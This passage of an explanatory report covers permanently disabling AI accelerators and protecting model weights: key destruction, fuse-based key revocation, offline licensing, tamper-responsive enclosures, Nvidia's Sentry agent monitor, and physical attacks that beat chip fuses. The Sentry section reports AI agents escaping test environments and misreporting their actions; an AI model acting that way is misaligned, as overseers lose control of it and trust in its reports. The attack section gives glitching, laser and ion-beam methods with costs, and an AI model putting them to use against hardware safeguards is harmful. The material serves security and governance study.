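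| The authoriser's signing key | New licences for every chip that needs one | The stored weights and any allowance already granted | A backup of the key |

Destroying one custodian's card key has little effect, but destroying three of the seven on the same day would leave only four custodians, one short of the quorum of five. They couldn't approve replacement cards if that also required a quorum. The module could still use its wrapping key to decrypt the weights key for approved servers, but nobody could change its rules. An owner might want this, as Apple did when it destroyed the administrator cards for the modules that protect its customers' iCloud keychains.

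Without the wrapping key, the company can't read even files it encrypted years ago, whereas destroying a signing key doesn't invalidate anything already signed. Under the proposed licensing schemes, chips would therefore run until they used up their current allowances and then stop, including chips belonging to customers who had done nothing wrong.

L.O.C.K. lets an owner tie a drive's data to several outside parties, each of which must supply its own access key before the drive can decrypt the data. The drive never stores these keys permanently, so if one party destroyed every copy of its key, the data would become unreadable after the drive next lost power. Any one party can therefore end access alone, unlike in a five-of-seven quorum, where five parties must agree to act.

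If the company destroys only the wrapping key, its idle accelerators can still run other models, and so can any that thieves have taken.

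## How does burning a fuse make a change permanent?

Destroying a key doesn't alter any chip. To change the accelerators themselves for good, the company would usually burn fuses, their one-time programmable bits.

### Inside an eFuse and an antifuse

An eFuse is a narrow strip that conducts electricity. In the typical design that IEEE's *eFuse* describes, the strip is polysilicon coated with cobalt silicide, which carries most of the current. To program the fuse, the chip sends an unusually high current through the strip. The moving electrons push metal atoms along with them, an effect called electromigration, until the strip barely conducts. Its resistance is then so high that the weak current used for reading can't carry the atoms back.

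IBM introduced the eFuse in 2004. Chip makers had previously cut fuses with a laser at a special station, but an eFuse can be programmed after the chip is packaged, so an owner can make a permanent change years after buying it. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS*, a 2007 paper from IBM, reports a programming time of 20 microseconds per fuse at 1.5 volts. At that speed, a chip could burn all 4,096 fuses in IBM's array one after another in about 0.08 seconds. According to an analysis of Intel and TSMC chips on Design & Reuse, later manufacturing processes no longer left polysilicon available for fuses, so chip makers had to find other materials.

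Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator, often the very thin oxide layer inside a transistor. A high enough voltage creates a conducting path through the oxide. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs, describes this as an irreversible breakdown. Software can't distinguish fuses from antifuses. In the designs below, a blank fuse of either kind reads as 0 and a programmed one as 1.

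A circuit reads a fuse by measuring how well the fuse conducts. Many chips read their fuses when they power on and then work from a copy. Microchip's *Holding Registers* describes a root of trust that loads its fuse values into registers after every power-on. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, copies the values of some of its fuses into small circuits that hold them only while the power is on.

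A newly burnt fuse may have no effect until the chip restarts. The CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* warns of this delay for fuses that the chip reads from a copy. An accelerator in the middle of a long training run could keep running under its old settings for weeks.

### Why the bits move in one direction

The same specification defines a command for writing fuses, which fails if it would turn any 1 back into a 0. Blank fuses can still be burnt later, even if the fuses next to them are already burnt. Suppose four fuses hold 0101, which is 5 in binary. Someone could burn one more to get 0111, or 7, but could never get 0110, or 6, because that would require repairing the last fuse.

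Stored values need protection even though no one can erase them, because an attacker who could burn extra bits might turn one valid setting into another. Designers can lock a group of fuses once it is complete, so that the chip refuses further writes to it. Such protection can fail. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found that AMD's EPYC Milan processors protected sensitive fuses from reading but not properly from writing.

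### A burnt fuse usually disables nothing by itself

Most security fuses are separate from the circuits that do a chip's work. Burning one records a fact, such as "key 2 is cancelled". The chip behaves differently only if its root of trust reads the fuse and acts on it. An attacker who can make the chip skip that check restores the old behaviour, even though the fuse is still burnt.

Burning a fuse can also weaken a chip's security. Caliptra, the CHIPS Alliance's open-source root of trust, has a fuse that disables the check that blocks old firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* prohibits manufacturers from burning this fuse on production devices. A chip with the fuse burnt would permanently accept old firmware, no matter how many bits of its version counter had been burnt.

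The proposed antifuses that would disable a whole accelerator directly would not depend on such a check.

### Barring old firmware

After a manufacturer fixes a security hole, the faulty firmware still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controls the chip's storage could reinstall it and use the hole again. To prevent this, the root of trust compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in fuses and refuses anything lower.

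An ordinary binary number can't serve as the minimum, because counting from 5 to 6 would turn a 1 into a 0. The counter instead burns one more fuse for each step:

- Minimum version 5: 00011111
- Minimum version 6: 00111111

Some fuses fail to burn, so the specification recommends storing each bit three times and counting it as 1 if any of the three reads as 1. If one fuse in a thousand failed, independently of the others, all three would fail only once in a billion. This uses three times as many fuses, so 32 fuses would give only ten steps. Caliptra sets aside 128 bits for the counter that covers its own firmware, enough to raise the minimum once a month for more than ten years. Once a counter is full, the chip still enforces the highest minimum but can't block any later version.

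The manufacturer doesn't have to raise the minimum with every release. It could ship version 10 with a minimum of 7, so customers who had trouble with it could go back to versions 7, 8 or 9. If the manufacturer set the minimum to 20 by mistake, it could not lower the minimum and would have to release firmware numbered 20 or higher.

In Caliptra's design, only code in permanent read-only memory burns these fuses, and only when signed firmware calls for it. An attacker who took over the running software therefore couldn't raise the minimum to a version that doesn't exist.

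### Cancelling a signing key

A rollback counter doesn't help if someone steals the manufacturer's signing key, because the thief can give malicious firmware any version number and sign it. The chip has to stop accepting signatures made with that key.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification for start-up code handles this with a list of up to four manufacturer keys of one common type, numbered 0 to 3, and four fuses, one for each key. A burnt fuse cancels the matching key. The list travels with the firmware, while the chip stores a fingerprint of it in fuses, so nobody can add a fifth key. At start-up, the root of trust:

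1. computes the fingerprint of the list and compares it with the fuses;
2. confirms that the key in use is the one on the list with that number;
3. checks whether that key's fuse is burnt;
4. verifies the signature;
5. compares the firmware's version with the minimum.

If any step fails, the chip rejects the firmware. Caliptra also requires a second manufacturer signature, meant to resist quantum computers, and signatures from the device's owner, but the example omits these.

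Suppose the manufacturer has been signing with key 0. The four fuses read 0000, and the rightmost digit represents key 0. To test key 0, the root of trust combines the fuse values with 0001 using AND, which gives a 1 only where both numbers have a 1. A result of 0000 means the key is still valid.

Thieves then steal key 0. The manufacturer releases new firmware signed with key 1, and owners install it and burn the rightmost fuse.

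| Fuses | Firmware signed with key 0 | Firmware signed with key 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 0000 | 0000 AND 0001 = 0000, accepted | 0000 AND 0010 = 0000, accepted |
| After: 0001 | 0001 AND 0001 = 0001, rejected | 0001 AND 0010 = 0000, accepted |

The thieves can still produce valid signatures with key 0, but the chip rejects their firmware at step 3, before it checks the signature.

The owner has to install the new firmware before burning the fuse, because otherwise the chip would reject the only firmware it had at the next restart. The manufacturer's list also holds only four keys, so cancelling three leaves one. Caliptra's reference layout has room for sixteen such lists, and a chip maker that used them all would not run out of keys for a long time.

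### Closing debugging and retiring the chip

Engineers testing a new chip need debugging ports that let them read its memory and control its processor. A thief could use the same ports, so the manufacturer closes them before shipping by burning fuses that move the chip to a new life-cycle state.

OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines these states, including the following.

| State | What works | Where the chip can go next |
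|---|---|---|
| Test unlocked | Processor, testing and debugging | Production, return or scrap |
| Production | Processor only | Return or scrap |
| Production end | Processor only | Scrap |
| Return to manufacturer | Processor, testing and debugging | Scrap |
| Scrap | Nothing except a port that reports the state | Nowhere |

When a faulty production chip is returned to its manufacturer, the manufacturer can reopen debugging with a secret code unique to that chip, but the hardware first erases everything the owner has stored in the chip's flash memory. The chip also derives its keys partly from its life-cycle state, so once that state changes, it can never produce its old keys again. The manufacturer can therefore diagnose the fault but can't read the owner's secrets. An owner who doesn't trust this arrangement can choose a chip in the "production end" state, which can never reopen debugging.

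Scrapping a chip is the closest thing in OpenTitan to a permanent off-switch. It requires neither a secret code nor the owner's consent, so anyone who can get the command to the chip can permanently disable it. Scrapping is meant for deliberate retirement, not as an automatic defence against attack. It disables only the security chip, and whether a larger machine would also stop working depends on how its designers connected the two.

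Life-cycle fuses are safer than key-cancelling fuses in one respect. If damage or an attack leaves life-cycle fuses in a pattern that matches no defined state, OpenTitan treats the chip as dead, whereas a key-cancelling fuse that fails to burn leaves the stolen key working.

### Overwriting a secret

Some chips store secret keys in fuses. No one can return burned fuses to blank, but a chip can destroy a key by burning every fuse that is still 0. The keys 10110010 and 01101100 would both become 11111111. An attacker can't later recover the key by skipping a check, because the fuses no longer hold it.

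The L.O.C.K. design for storage drives uses this method. According to the CHIPS Alliance, each drive has 4 to 16 slots, each with room for a 256-bit secret. A random secret has about 128 zeros, so erasing it burns about 128 fuses. The drive then moves on to the next slot. After the drive has used every slot, the owner can permanently switch it to a mode that doesn't need a secret in fuses, but later erasures then rely on the other key, which is in rewritable memory.

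ZeroRISC's *Tidying Up*, an account of adding this feature to an open-source fuse controller, explains that the chip must burn the fuses a few at a time because they need so much charge. If the power failed partway through, the chip might treat a partly erased secret as valid. ZeroRISC's controller therefore burns a marker that puts the secret off limits before erasing the secret itself.

A few fuses may also fail to burn. If three in a 256-bit secret stayed at 0, an attacker would learn three of its bits but still have to guess the other 253. The chip can tolerate some failures in the marker too, for example by accepting it once more than 90% of its fuses have burnt.

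### Phones, servers and AI accelerators that use fuses

Samsung's Galaxy phones have a fuse called the Knox warranty bit. If the phone starts with system software that Samsung hasn't approved, it burns the fuse. The phone still makes calls and runs apps, but it can no longer use Knox, Samsung's protected area for work data, and the data already there becomes inaccessible. Reinstalling Samsung's software doesn't restore access, because the burned fuse still records that the phone once ran unapproved software.

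AMD's Platform Secure Boot ties a server processor to one server maker. The maker burns a fingerprint of its public key into the processor's fuses, and from then on the processor starts only with firmware that the maker has signed. The processor works in other servers whose firmware is signed with the same key, but not in a rival's servers. Someone who buys it second-hand may find that it won't start in their machine, even though it isn't broken.

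There is less public evidence for AI accelerators. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, which lists "rollback protection and key revocation" among the card's security functions. A component called the CEC checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start. The quoted passage doesn't mention fuses, but Petrie reasons that rollback protection needs some secure, lasting memory to hold the minimum allowed firmware version. Neither function stops a GPU that is running approved firmware, so an H100 owner couldn't use them to shut down a stolen chip.

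Caliptra may make these details easier to check on future chips, since anyone can read its source code. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification covers data-centre processors, GPUs and other accelerators, and the CHIPS Alliance (2024) lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors. But a contributor may not have built Caliptra into a particular product, and each manufacturer decides how many fuses to include.

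### Why fuses suit machines better than people

Petrie guesses that an AI chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. One of his suggestions is to burn a bit whenever a chip uses up a licence, so that nobody can use the same licence twice. A chip with 100 spare bits and weekly licences would run out of bits in less than two years, so Petrie proposes making each licence last longer.

Using fuses to keep track of staff would be worse still. Suppose each of the example company's 10,000 accelerators had 32 fuses for cancelling employees' cards. Dismissing one custodian would mean burning one fuse in each of the 10,000 chips. If 2% of the accelerators were switched off or away for repair, 200 of them would still accept her card. The company couldn't reuse her fuse if it rehired her, and after 32 departures it would have no fuses left. In the hardware security module, an officer only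 has to delete one entry, and can add it back later.

The security module and the fuses work well together if the module controls who may act and the fuses determine which keys the chips accept. Suppose the company's accelerators have a root of trust like Caliptra, which checks the owner's signature on firmware as well as the manufacturer's. The security module holds the company's private firmware key and signs an update only when five of the seven custodians approve. The company can then dismiss a custodian without changing the accelerators, because she never had the firmware key.

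If the firmware key leaks, perhaps through a badly protected backup, changing the list of custodians doesn't help, because whoever has the key can sign firmware without using the module. The company therefore has to switch to a new key and burn the old key's fuse in every accelerator. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* includes fuses for cancelling owners' keys as well as manufacturers', and allows owners to burn them after the chip is in use.

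The module can also help the company find accelerators that have missed the update. Caliptra's attestation measurements include the minimum firmware version from its fuses. If the company raises that minimum in the same update, it can withhold the weights key from any accelerator that still reports the old minimum. The 200 machines that were off or under repair would then have to update before they could load the model.

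The stolen accelerators are harder to deal with. The company can configure its module never to release the weights key to them, but it can't burn their fuses remotely if the thieves keep them offline. The accelerators will keep running the approved firmware they already have, and the thieves have no reason to install an update that would cancel anything.

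## How could an AI accelerator be made to stop working for good?

Designers have proposed two ways to disable a stolen accelerator that never receives its owner's commands. The first is to build the chip so that it stops running if it doesn't receive regular permission, which does no permanent damage. The second is to put the chip in an enclosure that destroys it when someone breaks in.

### Licences that run out

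In 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues, and separately Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, proposed "offline licensing" for AI chips. The US had restricted exports of advanced chips, and its Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for technical ways to support the restrictions. A chip with offline licensing would need a signed licence to work, but it would not have to stay connected to the regulator. The licence would be a small file that the owner could receive by email and load onto a chip that has never been on the internet.

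Ansari reports that RAND compared its version to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already turns on processor features when a customer buys a licence. Those licences protect Intel's revenue, though, and don't have to withstand attacks by smugglers with access to a laboratory.

Petrie's 2024 paper on export controls worked out a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence names one chip, has its own ID number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. After checking its firmware, the chip would:

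1. look in its memory for a licence that names it, has a higher ID than any it has used before, and bears the regulator's valid signature;
2. record the ID as used and add the licence's cycles to a meter;
3. lower the meter as it works;
4. halt when the meter reaches zero, and look for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in about 7.7 days. Any cycles left on the meter disappear when the chip loses power.

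An owner who expected the regulator to stop issuing licences could save them up. Fifty of the sample licences would keep one chip running for more than a year after the cutoff. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

The main attraction of the firmware version was that it could be ready quickly. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months, that a more robust version would take six months, and that chips already in customers' hands could have it within a year. Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips was harder to do because it had to tell one kind of work from another, while a licence only has to turn the whole chip on or off.

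This design doesn't guarantee permanent revocation, because the regulator's public key is in the firmware. The manufacturer signs the firmware, so it could release a new version with a different regulator's key or with no licensing. Every chip that accepted the update would then work again.

### Ten thousand small off-switches

Petrie's September 2025 design moves the check from the firmware into the chip's circuits. It uses thousands of small circuits, called "security blocks", each of which needs its own licence.

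1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, 128 bits long. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuits, and checks that the licence matches the nonce it generated.
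5. If both checks succeed, the block raises its allowance, and the piece of essential logic that it controls can run until the allowance is gone.

That piece of logic can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the switch stops, data no longer reaches its destination, and any calculation that needs it fails. Getting a single block to work would not help a thief, who would have to get past most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits next to them.

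The licences need no protection in transit to the chip. A block rejects an altered licence because the signature no longer matches, and rejects a licence meant for another block because the nonce is wrong. An owner could therefore deliver licences on a storage device if the network failed. The main version of the block also stores only a public key, so it holds no secret for a thief to extract.

Some operators of data centres with no outside connections might still object to sending out thousands of random-looking nonces at regular intervals in this exchange, because someone could hide stolen data among them. Petrie estimates that a chip would send about 10 kilobytes of nonces each time. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is closer to what 1,000 blocks would need. Sending nonces for 10,000 blocks would take 160 kilobytes, which is still tiny.

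#### The cost in transistors

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. A compact one takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors. If the extra circuits used half a per cent of them, they would take up a similar but not identical share of the chip's area, because designers pack some circuits more tightly than others. That overhead is probably not the main difficulty. Engineers would also have to fit thousands of these circuits into a layout where signals have to arrive within a fraction of a nanosecond, and a flaw in the circuits could stop a customer's chip from working.

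#### The chance of a repeated nonce

An old licence would work again if a block happened to generate a nonce that the authoriser had already signed. Petrie estimates the chance of this from the number of past licences, assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences

The paper gives 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, ten times too many for those factors. There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any past licence is

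3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>−26</sup>

and not the 10<sup>−25</sup> in the paper. The slip may be in the number of blocks, since Petrie uses 10,000 per chip elsewhere, and that number would give the printed result.

The difference does not matter in practice. Even at the worse figure, if thieves had 10,000 chips, each with 10,000 blocks that all generated a new nonce every second, they would wait about 3 billion years on average for a single match. That match would unlock one block for the length of one licence.

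This assumes that the nonces are random, which is hard to verify from outside. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. One kind would replace the random number with a counter stored in antifuses, and about 2,000 antifuses per block would be enough for a licence every day for five years. Another would use a symmetric key, in case quantum computers become able to forge today's common signatures, although the chip would then contain a secret. A third would use no cryptography. The block and the authoriser would share 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence would have to include the 50 bits that the nonce selects. Each licence reveals part of the secret, so Petrie would issue these monthly instead of daily. Even then, a hundred licences could reveal up to half of it.

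### From expired to permanent

A halted chip is undamaged. If the police recovered the example company's 500 stolen accelerators, the authoriser could sign new licences and the company could have the chips running again the same day.

Destroying the authoriser's private key could stop an accelerator for good, as long as nobody can make the chip trust a different key. Petrie's 2025 design stores the matching public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes in the chip's physical pattern. Nobody can change that key later, so a new private key couldn't replace the destroyed one. Petrie also prefers mask ROM to writing the key into antifuses after manufacture, when somebody might write the wrong key by accident or on purpose.

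Destroying a signing key could therefore disable chips for good even if no one knows where they are, which burning fuses by command can't do. But it would disable every chip that trusts the key. If all 10,000 of the company's accelerators trusted one key, destroying it to disable the 500 stolen chips would also disable the 9,500 left behind, along with any other customers' chips that trusted it.

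Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can license only one batch. Separate keys could also limit how many working chips are lost when a key is deliberately destroyed, if the stolen chips happened to come from only a few batches. If the company's chips came in ten batches of 1,000 and all the stolen ones belonged to a single batch, the company would lose 500 working accelerators by destroying that batch's key. If the thieves had taken 50 from each batch, the company would have to destroy all ten keys and would lose every accelerator it had left.

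For an ordinary theft, refusing to sign has the same practical result as destroying the key. The only advantage of destroying the key is that nobody can reverse the decision later, whether by choice or under pressure. The chips remain physically intact, however, so a forgotten backup of the key would bring back every chip in the batch.

### Enclosures that destroy the chip

Licensing only works while the licence check stays in place. Physical destruction is a response to the risk that a thief will open the hardware and try to remove the check.

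The most detailed proposals come from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. A flexHEG device would seal an accelerator and a small "guarantee processor" in one enclosure. The guarantee processor would monitor the accelerator's work and could enforce rules about it. For example, it could block the accelerator if the owner hadn't installed a firmware update in the last three months. The owner could reverse this block by installing the update.

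The simplest enclosure is tamper-evident, which means that it shows an inspector whether someone has opened it. That may be enough in a data centre that inspectors visit regularly, but it does nothing about chips in a warehouse that no inspector can find. A tamper-responsive enclosure would act by itself:

1. A fine conductor runs back and forth through the enclosure's wall, and a circuit continuously measures its electrical properties. A drill or a cut changes the reading. Other sensors can look for radiation, laser light, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature.
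2. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone unplugs the device.
3. When a sensor detects an intrusion, the device erases its keys and, if the designers want permanent disablement, destroys the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do the destroying.

| Method | How it would damage the chip | Could it go on existing accelerators? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored charge | Large capacitors, charged during normal use, release a voltage that the chip's circuits can't withstand | Yes, because the main chip doesn't change |
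| Mass antifuse programming | A high voltage sets thousands or millions of antifuses that the chip needs to leave blank | No, because designers have to build the antifuses into the chip |
| Heat | A small electrical pulse ignites nanothermite, a fast-burning material on the chip's surface | Uncertain, and the most experimental of the three |

The chip's logic would work only with a particular pattern of antifuses, so skipping a start-up check wouldn't revive a disabled chip.

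Speed may be a problem. Petrie and Aarne want a response within about a millisecond. IBM's eFuses took 20 microseconds each to program. At that speed, setting a thousand antifuses one after another would take 20 milliseconds, and setting a million would take 20 seconds. Antifuses in a modern chip may be faster or slower, but a design with millions of them would almost certainly have to set many at once and need enough stored energy to do so after the thief had cut the power.

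Capacitors look like the most practical choice if the mechanism is needed soon, because they require only fairly simple additions around the chip and a manufacturer could add them without waiting for a new generation of accelerators. However, parts added later are easier to remove, so the capacitors would need to sit inside the enclosure with everything else.

#### Milder responses

The flexHEG overview suggests that early systems could make do with ordinary locks, seals and cameras, plus a makeshift response that erases the device's memory and its boot ROM, which holds the code the device needs to start. This would make the device useless to a casual thief but leave the chip unharmed, so someone with a copy of the erased code and a way to write it back might revive it.

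Petrie and Aarne see the same difficulty with another option, a physically unclonable function. This derives a key from tiny physical irregularities, in this case those of the enclosure's wall, so breaking the wall destroys the key without a battery or explosive. If the accelerator's firmware were encrypted with that key, the chip could not start once the wall was broken. But a determined attacker who obtained the unencrypted firmware just once, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer, could restart every chip of that model. Measuring the wall and working out the key might also take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors.

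#### Why the owner couldn't trigger it

In the flexHEG proposal, the sensors and the destructive response form a closed system, separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely, whether a hacker or the company that owns the accelerators.

Thieves who plugged in a stolen flexHEG device without opening it wouldn't trigger the enclosure. If the device also needed licences, it would halt when its allowance ran out, but it would still be recoverable. The enclosure would destroy it only if the thieves then tried to break in. The company might never find out whether a stolen accelerator had been destroyed or had only halted.

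### Cooling and repairs

Manufacturers have sealed small security devices in tamper-responsive enclosures for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the top FIPS 140 rating on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. An AI accelerator is much harder to seal, mainly because of heat. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater.

The chip's heat has to cross the enclosure's wall. If the wall passes between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well, while still containing the sensors. If the cooling plate goes inside too, the wall needs openings for air or liquid, and a thief could push a probe through one. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam, which would let air through without leaving a straight path for a probe. A radio sensor inside could record the foam's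 exact shape and detect any change. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would cross the wall.

Repairs are also a problem, because technicians can't get inside an enclosure that destroys its contents when opened. The more accelerators it contains, the sooner one is likely to fail. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chances of at least one failure would be as follows.

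| Accelerators in one enclosure | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 72 | 97.5% |

Nvidia's NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that works as one large machine, holds 72 accelerators. At this hypothetical failure rate, a sealed rack would lose between three and four of them a year. An owner could include spares from the start, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory, but someone would have to buy chips that sit idle until others fail. Spares also suit some networks better than others. In an NVL72, every accelerator connects through central switches, so the rest can work around a failed one. Google's TPU chips connect to their neighbours in a grid, where one failure complicates the routes between the others.

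Small enclosures avoid most of this waste but need a custom design for each model of accelerator. Large ones are quicker to introduce, especially if they match a standard server tray or rack. Petrie and Aarne point out that the enclosure could even be the whole data centre. But a large enclosure gives an attacker more surface to search for a flaw, and one successful break-in would expose everything inside.

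Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that buyers would normally accept 1–2% in extra cost, perhaps 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported it. Spare accelerators alone could use up the smaller budgets in a sealed rack, since four spares in a rack of 72 come to more than 5%.

### How close are these designs to production?

Ansari's survey of April 2026 classes hardware-embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", the third of four categories. The first is "currently deployable", the second is "near-term", which needs engineering but no fundamental research, and the fourth is "speculative". Where published sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

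The rating covers Petrie's blocks, the flexHEG enclosures and RAND's offline licensing, but they probably don't all deserve the same one. Ansari rates a related mechanism, licensing through accelerators' existing security features, as near-term in its commercial form. He gives it the "requires R&D" rating only when the licence has to withstand a state with physical access to the chip. Companies might therefore get a licensing system that deters ordinary thieves much sooner than governments could get one they would trust in a treaty.

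Some of the necessary components are established technology, including compact signature-checking circuits, random number generators, antifuses and tamper sensors. Researchers have also built a flexHEG prototype that monitors a chip's power consumption, but this is far from disabling the chip. No one has shown a full-sized accelerator that halts without a licence or destroys itself when opened.

Even a finished design would take years to have much effect, because chips built to it would have to replace the accelerators already in use. Two published estimates divide this delay into the same parts.

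| Estimate | Adding the feature to new chips | Displacing or outnumbering old chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and colleagues, as Ansari reports | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent because they share an author. Petrie and Aarne call their estimate of 1–4 years rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. Their second figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which studied how quickly each generation of Nvidia chips stopped being useful for training frontier models. If companies bought new chips more slowly than before, the old ones would stay useful longer and the total would rise.

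The timeline runs from when a manufacturer begins serious work. One that started in December 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030, so they give much attention to parts that could be added to existing accelerators.

Old accelerators would keep working after this period but would no longer be competitive for training the largest models. The example company's 10,000 accelerators have no security blocks and could never be fitted with them, so whoever stole 500 of the accelerators could keep using them until they wore out.

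### Nvidia's Sentry

Nvidia's Sentry does something quite different from an off-switch, although it has been called a "kill switch". *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) covered Sentry in September 2026, the day after its launch. Nvidia (2026) presented it as a response to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments and, in some cases, misreported what they had done.

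Sentry is software that runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's networking, storage and security. In Nvidia's reference design, an agent's programs run on an ordinary processor and can reach the AI model only through BlueField. Sentry inspects this traffic, checks each request against a set of policies and can cut the agent off. It also examines the memory the agent runs in, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own reports (Nvidia, 2026). An agent that took over the host computer would still not control BlueField.

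So the hardware separates the guard from the agent, but it doesn't make the guard's actions permanent. On its cybersecurity product page, Nvidia advertises quarantine within milliseconds but doesn't explain whether or how an operator can lift one. It seems very likely that an operator can, because Nvidia describes Sentry as enforcing policies, which administrators write and can normally rewrite, and because a quarantine isolates an agent without destroying anything. That would put a quarantine in the same grade of permanence as account settings.

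Sentry also acts on agents rather than chips. After it quarantines an agent, the model's weights are still there, and the accelerators that ran the model can serve another agent. Sentry would not stop thieves from using the 500 stolen accelerators in their own servers.

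## Can a destroyed key or burnt fuse be undone or bypassed?

The thieves who took the 500 accelerators can work on them in private for as long as they like. To defeat a permanent revocation, they could try to reverse the change, bypass the check that reads it, use a secret that someone copied beforehand, or forge evidence that the change took place. Destroyed keys and burnt fuses have different weak points.

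| Failure | Destroyed key | Burnt fuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the change | Means guessing the key, which is hopeless if it was random | Means physically repairing or rewiring each chip |
| Bypassing the check | There is no check to bypass | The main threat, because a chip can ignore a fuse that is still burnt |
| Copying the secret beforehand | The main threat, because any copy restores access | Matters only if the fuses hold a secret |
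| Forging evidence | A log or certificate may be wrong while a copy survives | A chip may report settings or firmware that it doesn't have |

An attacker who controls every program on a server still can't decrypt the weights without the key. Most burnt fuses, however, have an effect only if the chip reads and acts on them.

Reversal is the least promising option for an attacker. A focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that can image, cut and add microscopic connections, might in principle let someone wire around a burnt fuse, but none of the attacks below did this.

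### Ignoring a burnt fuse

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a small, cheap processor that keeps its security settings and secrets in antifuses. The company offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from one, and doubled the prize after a month without a winner. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes four winning attacks, all of which needed physical access to the chip. The company paid $20,000 for each.

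Aedan Cullen disturbed the chip's power supply during start-up, which made it misread its settings and open its debugging port, even though the fuses that closed the port were still burnt. Marius Muench and Kévin Courdesses got the chip to run software without a valid signature, Muench by briefly dropping the voltage and Courdesses by using a laser. Courdesses built his own laser equipment, and *Security Highlight* (2025), published by the test-instrument maker Keysight, puts the cost of such systems at less than €1,000.

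These attacks succeeded even though the RP2350 has circuits that detect voltage glitches and halt the chip. Raspberry Pi afterwards lowered its estimates of how well the detectors worked and how much a laser attack cost. Changing the chip's settings could block Muench's attack, but the company had no fix for the other two and expected to need a revised chip.

An accelerator whose firmware checks for a licence could fail in the same way. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching as the most common physical attack on the signature check that protects firmware. Designers can repeat important checks and compare the outcomes, but the RP2350 results suggest buyers should ask for evidence that such defences work.

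### Reading antifuses under a microscope

The fourth winning team, from the security company IOActive, copied the contents of the memory. Manufacturers had long marketed antifuses as almost impossible to read. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) showed that programmed and blank cells differ clearly in brightness under a focused ion beam.

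The equipment costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent it out for about $200 an hour, or $365 with staff assistance. After practicing on blank chips, the team needed only one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on the machine. Four hours with staff assistance would cost $1,460, plus the preparation. Reading a 256-bit key with an older method, which examines cells in cross-section, would have cost more than half a million dollars.

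Each bright spot in the attack's image represents a pair of cells and doesn't show which of the two is programmed, so an attacker can read a key completely only if its partner cells are blank. Zonenberg and colleagues think this is common. Storing the opposite of each bit in its partner cell defeats the basic attack. The team tested only one memory design, made with a much older manufacturing process than current AI accelerators use, but they expect the technique to work on many other designs.

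Preparing the chip for imaging also destroys it. A secret unique to one accelerator therefore wouldn't help thieves run that accelerator, though it might let them decrypt its data or impersonate it. If thousands of accelerators shared one secret, thieves could destroy one to unlock the rest. If the owner had already overwritten the secret by burning all its remaining fuses, the image would show only ones and thieves couldn't recover the secret from it.

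### The fuses in AMD's EPYC Milan processors

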